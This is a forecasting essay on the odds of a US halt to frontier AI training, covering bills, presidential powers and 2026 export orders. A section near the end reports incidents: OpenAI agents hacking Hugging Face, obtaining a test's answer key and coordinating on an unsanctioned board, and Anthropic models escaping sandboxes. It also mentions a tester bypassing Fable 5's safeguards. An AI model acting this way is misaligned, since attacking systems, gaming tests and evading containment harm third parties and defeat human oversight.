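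On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

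He has put his name and a city's on the plan, so failure would embarrass him. That commits him to trying, but not to halting anything in Britain. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Even a signed compact wouldn't bind American developers unless Washington turned it into law. The forecast for the reference question should therefore barely change. It would change more if a draft mentioned limits on training and the United States didn't object.

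### When a hostile president softens

An opponent's change of mind is more informative than another speech by a supporter, but presidents can soften by very different amounts. The last row repeats the earlier example of a president's conversion for comparison. The other probabilities are also judgements, and the last column again starts from 2 percent.

| What the president does | If a pause is coming | If none is coming | Ratio | New estimate |
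|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes that some rules may be needed | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| Asks Congress for power to block dangerous models | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 6.4% |
| Endorses a binding halt to training | 60% | 3% | 20 | 29% |

Trump has already softened his tone once. On 13 September he acknowledged a need for some regulation without giving specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but he reversed himself by the following afternoon. Later in the autumn the White House issued an accord with the industry that, by Amodei's account, advocated embedded evaluators. His administration can evidently move towards supervising AI companies while he continues to denounce a slowdown, so a softer tone alone is weak evidence that a pause is coming.

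Such quick changes also weaken the strongest signal, a president's endorsement of a halt. The 3 percent chance of an endorsement when no pause follows has to cover the times a president backs a halt one day and forgets it the next. For a president who often does that, 8 percent might be fairer, which would lower the ratio to 7.5 and the new estimate to 13 percent. Forecasters could wait a week or two to see whether officials start drafting something, but if officials do, the forecasters will have updated late.

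The reason for the change also matters. A president's endorsement of a pause would add less evidence the day after a major AI accident than in a quiet month, because many presidents would endorse one after an accident.

### Ratios for each kind of statement

The ranges below apply to the reference question when the forecaster didn't already expect the statement. Amodei's call and Trump's refusal together have a ratio close to 1.

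| Statement | Ratio | Reason | Confirmed by | Cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President endorses a binding halt to training | 6 to 25 | Rare, and the speaker can act | A draft order or bill within weeks | A retraction, or a voluntary deal instead |
| President asks for power to block dangerous models | 2 to 5 | A useful step, but blocking may cover only release | Text that covers training | Text that covers only release |
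| President concedes that some rules are needed | 1 to 1.4 | Common and free | A named rule and a date | The next hostile post |
| President rejects a slowdown | 0.5 to 0.9 | Leaders often reverse after disasters | A veto threat | A major accident |
| Agency head claims legal authority to halt training | 3 to 10 | Rare, and seldom said without White House approval | A formal notice to developers | A contradiction from the president |
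| US and Chinese leaders announce limits on training | 5 to 15 | Removes the main argument against a US halt | Agreed inspections | Talks that lapse |
| Committee chair promises a vote on a pause | 1.5 to 4 | Controls the agenda but not the result | A scheduled vote | Loss of the chair |
| Committee chair backs an emergency kill switch | 1 to 1.3 | A power that officials may never use | A trigger that includes training runs | A narrow definition of emergency |
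| Ordinary member or candidate backs a pause | 1 to 1.2 | Common, and often popular with voters | Support from party leaders | Silence after the election |
| Company head asks for a coordinated slowdown | 1 to 1.5 | May suit the leader, and may replace a law | Lobbying for binding limits | Calling a pause undesirable |
| Company head asks for a binding halt that includes the company | 2 to 5 | Costly if granted, and so far very rare | Stopping its own runs first | Conditions that rivals will never meet |
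| Foreign leader seeks principles on human control | 1 to 1.2 | No power over US developers | US support for limits on training | A text with no limits |
| Former official takes either side | 0.95 to 1.05 | No power and little to lose | The president repeating it | The president ignoring it |

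## Bills and their progress through a legislature

Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills and pass few, so forecasters learn little from a new bill and much more from one that keeps advancing. On 23 July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate frontier AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as House bill 9925. The House numbers bills roughly in order, so its members had introduced nearly 10,000 in less than 19 months.

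### From draft to law

Sponsors often begin by seeking comments on a discussion draft, which has no legal standing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes one that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as the Great American AI Act of 2026. Critics complained that it would override too many state laws. Whitford's (2026) *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* reports that the FRONTIER Act, which followed within weeks, took account of that criticism.

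After a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to one or more committees. The FRONTIER Act went to two, the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify. The chair also decides whether to hold a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Party leaders then decide whether the chamber votes on it. If the bill passes, the other chamber has to pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it.

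A senator can try to skip most of these steps by asking the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, but a single objection stops the request. On 29 September 2026, an objection stopped such a request for a bill that would have made government review of AI models mandatory. The request and the objection are both weak evidence about whether a bill will pass, because either takes only one of the 100 senators.

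Every unfinished bill expires when a Congress ends. Two Republican senators, two Democrats and an independent introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024) on 19 December 2024, and it expired 15 days later. The AI bills of 2026 will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first. Most of their sponsors will probably reintroduce them in the next Congress, so reintroduction should barely raise the estimated probability of a pause. If a sponsor quietly drops a bill, that is a reason to lower the estimate.

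### How many bills survive each stage

The official numbering of bills and public laws shows that Congress enacted 274 laws from more than 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, or about 1.7 percent, and 362 from about 15,000 in the previous two years, or 2.4 percent. *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (John Nay, 2017) reports that 2,513 of the nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015 were enacted, or 3.6 percent. All three figures count a bill as failed even if Congress copied its text into a larger bill that passed.

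Most bills die in committee. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) examined 51,762 bills introduced in the House between 1993 and 2010 and found that about 13 percent got out of committee. Roughly a third of the bills that pass one chamber become law, according to GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation. About 98 percent of the bills that passed both chambers from 2017 to 2024 became law. Congress produced 1,422 public laws in that period, while Trump and Biden vetoed 23 bills and Congress overrode one of those vetoes.

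The likelihood ratio of each step is the odds of enactment after it divided by the odds before it. Clearing a committee, for example, raises the odds from 0.037 to 0.37, a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Stage reached | Bills out of 1,000 | Chance of becoming law | Ratio for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1,000 | 3.6% | |
| Committee approval | 133 | 27% | 9.9 |
| Passage by one chamber | About 108 | 33% | 1.3 |
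| Passage by both chambers | About 37 | 98% | About 100 |

These ratios are rough because the rows combine different years and the committee figure covers only the House. The ratio for the first floor vote is small because House leaders rarely schedule a vote they expect to lose, so the vote adds little information. A vote in the second chamber is more informative because that chamber has different leaders and often a different majority. The table omits hearings because these sources don't count them separately. Chairs hold many hearings on bills they never bring to a vote, so a ratio between 1 and 2 is reasonable for a hearing.

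The averages also include many bills that nobody opposes, such as those that name post offices. AI bills have made less progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### What predicts passage

Yano and colleagues trained a statistical model on the earlier bills and tested it on those of 2009 and 2010, of which 12.6 percent survived committee. Predicting failure every time would have been wrong for only 12.6 percent of these bills, so a useful model has to have a lower error rate. Their model did somewhat better when given the sponsor's identity, whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, and whether the sponsor sat on the committee or chaired it. Adding the bill's text improved it further. In most of the Congresses they studied, bills from the majority party survived committee about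 three times as often as bills from the minority.

Nay trained models on past Congresses to predict which bills would become law in the next one, and repeated this up to the Congress of 2013 and 2014. When a bill was introduced, its sponsor and other circumstances predicted enactment better than its wording did. With the latest data on each bill, the wording predicted better, probably in part because committees rewrite bills that they mean to pass. Combining the two always worked best. Accuracy is a poor measure here too, since predicting failure for every bill would have been right more than 96 percent of the time. For a pause bill, forecasters should look first at the sponsors and later at the amendments.

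Bills with support from both parties are also more likely to pass. In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023), Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman found that members who attract cosponsors from the other party get more of their bills through, whichever party has the majority. Part of the reason must be that popular bills attract both cosponsors and votes. A companion bill, which is the same text introduced in the other chamber, is a weaker sign because it needs only one sponsor there.

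The sponsors of the main AI bills gain one advantage in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Trahan also sits on Energy and Commerce, the main committee for the FRONTIER Act, although assignments can change with a new Congress. American Action Forum updates its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* every two weeks. The tracker lists each federal AI bill's sponsor, number of cosponsors, companion, committee and status, so forecasters can check most of these predictors in a few minutes.

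The final predictor is whether a pause is attached to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass, above all the annual defense bill. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the defense act for 2026 included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A halt to private training would be harder to attach, because congressional leaders drop clauses that might stop the whole bill from passing. Supporters of a freeze on state AI laws tried to attach it to a large budget bill in July 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

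### Which of the live bills could stop training

By December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues: Schiff's MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest as safety regulation, but a fourth bill, from Sanders and Casar, is the most likely to produce a yes on the reference question.

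| Bill | What officials could stop | Could it produce a yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar | Advanced development, until a new department writes safety rules | Yes, directly, if the threshold catches planned runs |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, in an emergency; later, capability growth above a set rate | Only if an official uses the powers widely |
| FRONTIER Act | Deployment, under the July version's emergency orders | Probably not |
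| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | Not through licensing alone |
| House kill-switch bill | A running model, in an emergency | Probably not |

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill's temporary pause on advanced development while the department writes its rules is the relevant clause for this forecast, because neither the ban nor the new department would stop a training run already under way. The pause would almost certainly last more than 90 days, since a new department has to hire staff before it can write rules. By comparison, the July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days for each of three sets of rules (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The pause would also apply to every developer above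 the threshold, so it should meet the two-company condition.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would mainly license releases of AI models and would let training continue. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so passing it might change less in practice than its text suggests. Outside organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

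The FRONTIER Act defines danger broadly but offers a narrow remedy. It counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident, including a loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version, points out that three of the four don't require anyone to have been harmed. But the emergency orders in that version would suspend deployment, according to Whitford. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

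SAFE contains two clauses that could apply to training. The first would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment. The orders would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. An order against one company's model would fail the two-developer test, and an emergency might well end within 90 days. The commerce secretary is also a member of the president's cabinet and is unlikely to use the authority against the president's wishes.

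The second clause would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as, in effect, the power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would slow developers without stopping training that people supervise. A tight limit on inputs such as computing power could stop large training runs and resolve the forecasting question as yes. Because the draft leaves the choice of measures to officials, forecasters would learn much less from its passage than from the first limits CAISI published.

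The bipartisan kill-switch bill in the House would generally cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Companies would have to be able to shut a model down completely, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. Over 90 days the fine could reach $1.8 billion, enough to make most companies obey. But the bill is aimed at models that are already running, so a developer could comply while training another.

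Two Senate proposals could overtake these bills but have the same limitation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models for testing before release, according to *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (Biometric Update). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. Other Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would force through a bill of their own before losing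 control in January. One candidate was a bill that senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were discussing, but they seemed far from a deal.

### The votes needed against a hostile president

A bill the president supports needs 218 votes in a full House and, in most cases, 60 in the Senate to end debate. If Trump vetoed a pause, Congress would need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override him, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but that wouldn't help them override a veto.

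The task looks much the same for any plausible size of the new Democratic majorities. The table assumes that every seat is filled and that every Democrat and every independent who sides with the party votes for the pause.

| Chamber | Democratic seats | Republicans needed to override | Share of all Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 225 | 65 | 31% |
| House | 235 | 55 | 28% |
| House | 245 | 45 | 24% |
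| Senate | 51 | 16 | 33% |
| Senate | 53 | 14 | 30% |
| Senate | 55 | 12 | 27% |

Between a quarter and a third of Republicans in each chamber would have to vote against their president, and each Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one. SAFE, a milder proposal, had one Republican sponsor in early December. The number of Republican cosponsors on a pause bill is therefore worth watching. An increase from none to three would show that the idea had become respectable in the party, but the bill would still be dozens of votes short.

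Congress can enact a bill over a president's objections when support for it is overwhelming. Trump vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The threat of an override can also lead a president to sign a bill he opposes. In 2017 Trump objected to a bill imposing sanctions on Russia but signed it after it passed by 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate. The margin on a pause bill would therefore be more informative than its passage. A House vote of 230 to 200 would probably lead to a veto, while a vote of 300 to 130 would suggest that Trump might have to accept the bill.

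### Laws that take effect too late

Even an enacted law can take effect too late to count for the reference question. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. For its limits on capability growth to stop anyone by 31 December 2028, the president would have to sign it by 30 June 2027, less than six months after the new Congress convenes. CAISI would also need to have the limits ready on the day the measures take effect. Unless Congress shortens the delay, SAFE can realistically make the answer yes only through its emergency orders.

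A law whose halt depended on rules due within 180 days would have to be enacted by about 4 July 2028, and earlier in practice because agencies often miss such deadlines. The Sanders-Casar approach avoids this problem if the pause starts on enactment and the rules come later. Forecasters should check the effective date in each new version of a bill, since committees often change it to win votes.

Congress can move quickly after a disaster. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the usual slow pace would be a poor guide to the weeks after a major AI accident.

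### From the progress of a bill to the chance of a pause

The ratios for ordinary bills measure the chance that a bill becomes law. They can't be used directly to forecast the reference question, because a president or a judge could impose a pause while every bill stayed in committee. The next table adapts them to a bill that would itself halt training, such as the one from Sanders and Casar. All the counts in it are judgements. It starts from a 2 percent chance of a pause, or 200 out of 10,000 possible futures, and assumes that a statute imposes 50 of those pauses. In some of the other 150 futures, an alarmed Congress also advances a bill.

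| Furthest stage known | Out of 200 futures with a pause | Out of 9,800 without one | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee approves the bill | 80 | 588 | 6.7 | 12% |
| One chamber passes it | 65 | 245 | 13 | 21% |
| Both chambers pass it | 53 | 78 | 33 | 40% |
| It becomes law | 50 | 10 | 245 | 83% |

Each ratio already accounts for all of a bill's progress since introduction, so forecasters should use only the ratio for the latest stage. The estimate is 40 percent after both chambers pass the bill because a veto would still be likely, whereas an ordinary bill at that stage is almost certain to become law. The estimate stays below 100 percent even after enactment because a court could block the law or it could take effect too late.

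The committee ratio of 6.7 depends heavily on which committee acts and why. A chair might let a pause bill through to please campaigners, knowing that the leadership would never schedule a vote. If committees approved a pause bill in 15 percent of futures without a pause, rather than 6 percent, the ratio would fall to 2.7 and the estimate to 5 percent.

Bills that create licences or emergency powers warrant much smaller ratios. Enacting SAFE might warrant a ratio of 1.5 to 2.5, mainly because its emergency orders would give officials a clearer legal basis for acting after an accident. Enacting the MONITOR Act might warrant a ratio of 1.1 to 1.5.

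### State bills and laws

States have gone furthest in proposing binding halts to training, though a state pause would not count under the reference question. On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* groups these recommendations with federal proposals for emergency shutdowns and warns that undefined triggers, untested controls and weak oversight could leave teams exposed. On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

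The Assure Act, a California bill, would put outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that it would also extend the state's existing rules to more companies and to model development. Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bill. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to make it urgent.

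A developer can comply with the three state laws already enacted without interrupting a training run. California's SB 53 requires safety assessments and reports. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

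State action could still change the federal forecast, because Congress can override it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how states kept passing AI laws while the Trump administration pushed for a single national policy. MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE would let stricter state laws stand, but the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. If California halted training, developers would lobby hard for a federal law to replace the halt, and Congress might offer them licensing in exchange. A California moratorium should therefore raise the estimate for a federal pause only slightly, with a ratio of perhaps 1.1 to 1.5.

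## What governments do without new laws, and what sets them off

Congress usually needs months to pass a law, but a president can restrict an AI company in an afternoon. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it took both models offline for everyone, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The order applied to finished models, so for the reference question, forecasters still need to know whether a president could use similar powers to halt training, and what kind of event would lead to that.

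### The powers a president already has

LawAI's legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks export controls and the Defense Production Act among the most promising of the federal powers that might apply to frontier models. But it concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation.

Under the rules of a 2018 export control law, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence before exporting a named item. Officials don't have to consult the public first, and they keep the letters secret. According to Just Security, such letters often precede broader public restrictions. Officials had often used them to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but the June letter was the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI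 model.

Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, and the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar order could disrupt a training run by shutting out the foreign researchers who work on it. But a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing, so it could lawfully continue, and the reference question would resolve no.

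Even the order on access was legally doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules require a "release" of technology. Fable's users see its answers but never its weights (the numbers that make it work) or its code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department's best reply is probably that rivals can train their own models on a large number of Fable's answers, a method called distillation. But the rules exempt the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

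The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this "without precedent", though the law firm accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking ability gave the department a factual basis. EFF, a digital rights group, objects on free-speech grounds, because American courts accepted in 1990s encryption cases that code is speech. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government withdrew the order on 30 June, so the courts may never rule on it.

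The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to deny some cloud services to Russia. According to Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker legal basis than export law for restricting access to a model, partly because Congress exempted "informational materials" from it. It would apply even less well to a domestic training run, although government lawyers could cite developers' foreign investors as the foreign interest.

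The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, comes closest to giving the president power over AI training itself. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the president can make companies fill government orders first, force them to accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The government once used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum. In principle, a president could assign so many AI chips to defense work that the largest training runs would have to stop. But the government has barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, and Congress meant the act to increase production.

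*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the Defense Production Act (DPA) doesn't clearly allow the government even to demand a model for testing. Joe Biden used it in 2023 only to make AI companies report on their training and tests. Most of the act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Forecasters should therefore check which are still in force.

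Procurement, the government's power as a customer, is legally simpler but has a narrower reach. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never given an American company. Anthropic lost business from both steps but remained free to train any model it liked.

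| Power | What it reaches | Could it stop training? | Main weakness in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Weights, chips and, arguably, access by foreigners | Only indirectly, by excluding foreign staff | Using a model may not be an export |
| Emergency economic powers | Transactions with a foreign interest | Very unlikely | Exemption for informational materials |
| Defense Production Act | Contracts, services and facilities needed for defense | Possibly, by reassigning chips | Vague wording and a purpose that doesn't fit |
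| Procurement | Government customers and contractors | No | Signs of retaliation |

A judge would probably ask whether Congress had clearly granted such a power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when officials claim vast authority from vague wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Judges tend to defer more when officials can show a specific security threat, so an order stopping one dangerous training run might survive, while one stopping every developer would be harder to defend.

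Developers would most likely obey under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. An order that looked certain to lose in court could still last if nobody challenged it. Anthropic negotiated when the June letter arrived. Rozenshtein quotes the former judge James Baker as saying that a potential authority can be "sufficient leverage" even if nobody invokes it. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and given it until that Friday to accept his terms. Such threats can change companies' behavior, but they don't count under the reference question.

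### When officials saw a security threat

The main restrictions of 2026 began with fears about hacking.

| Trigger | Response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic reveals the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | 2 June: an executive order sets up vetting before release | No |
| June: a tester gets past Fable 5's safeguards | 12 June: an order leads Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Officials partly lift it on 26 June and end it on 30 June | Yes |
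| June: OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 for officials | 26 June: OpenAI limits the release at their request. They clear a broad launch by 8 July | No |
| July: officials want more control over early access | Mid-July: the government reportedly starts deciding which partners get new models | Disputed |
| August: the June order's deadline for a framework arrives | Early August: officials finish the framework but don't publish it | No, at least in name |

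Anthropic chose to give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House then asked the company not to add more, partly because officials worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government.

The executive order came eight weeks after the announcement. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service,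 2026) warns that companies could decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking.

Ten days after signing that voluntary scheme, the administration issued a compulsory order. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost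 nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

For forecasting, how little officials needed to act matters more than who was right. Nobody had been harmed, the evidence was disputed, and the head of the export-control bureau later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). But the order lasted only 18 days. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers after two weeks, and ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

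On 24 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer during a preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request grew out of talks with the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, and describes it as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to a company that refused, agreed and started with about 20 customers, but said that this shouldn't become the long-term default. If a threat is enough to make the next company comply, officials need fewer binding orders, which makes a yes on the reference question less likely even as government control grows.

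In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said officials would now decide which companies could use new models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

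Companies discussed the new vetting framework with officials at the White House on 4 August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The government still hadn't published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026), or by mid-October, when Lawfare ran Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which calls the arrangement de facto licensing. Conner makes the same case at greater length for the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), arguing that no single step amounts to a licence, but that companies that have watched the government punish a refusal aren't volunteering. Forecasters should count his two articles as one opinion. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, separately described the June directive as the mandatory clearance that the executive order had disclaimed.

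Even if Conner is right, the system controls releases and not training.

### When AI agents got out of control

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) cites reporting that the agents combined previously unknown flaws at both organisations, obtained the answer key to their test and took more than 17,000 actions against the platform. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

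More cases soon emerged, including Anthropic models that had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them during tests. Researchers disagreed about what the cases showed. Stephen Casper pointed out that none of the 19 incidents associated with the UK AI Security Institute involved "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals. Dylan Hadfield-Menell noted that evaluators had switched off some external guardrails. An official who wanted to play down the incidents could call them testing accidents.

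The administration's main response came two to three months after the break-in. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

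The accord had no dates at first. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the task force and the signatories agreed on when they met on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

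The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took the only compulsory step. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies have to answer, but they can keep training models while they do.

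### Why the responses differed

An administration opposed to slowing AI down took eight weeks to set up vetting after the Mythos announcement, but only days to order restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It responded to the Hugging Face attack with a pledge and, later, a timetable. The simplest explanation is that officials care more about hackers and foreign governments misusing a model than about a model escaping its developer's control. The June order fits this explanation, since the testing it sets up covers only hacking ability.

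But the Hugging Face attack was also a hack, so the type of danger can't be the whole explanation. The available remedies also differed. Officials could keep outsiders from misusing a model by blocking its release, but that wouldn't stop agents from misbehaving inside the company. An order to prevent that would have to restrict internal use or training, and the president has much weaker legal powers over those.

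Which company is involved may also matter. The only binding order hit Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the government reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. Security fears also led to restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but the government requested those rather than ordering them. The drawbacks of restrictions were also growing. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6, and Sacks warned that the United States could lose the race if rules slowed it down.

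A forecaster can't tell from one binding order which of these explanations is right. A second case could help, especially a security scare at a company on good terms with the White House, or a loss of control at one that isn't.

### A step towards a pause, or a substitute for one

Each of these explanations fits very different forecasts. The restrictions could be early steps towards a pause. Officials now have a threshold for covered models, classified tests, a task force and some practice at telling companies to wait, so a frightened president could order a halt faster in 2027 than in 2025. If the restrictions are early steps, we would expect officials to start vetting training as well as releases, and to add penalties to the written rules.

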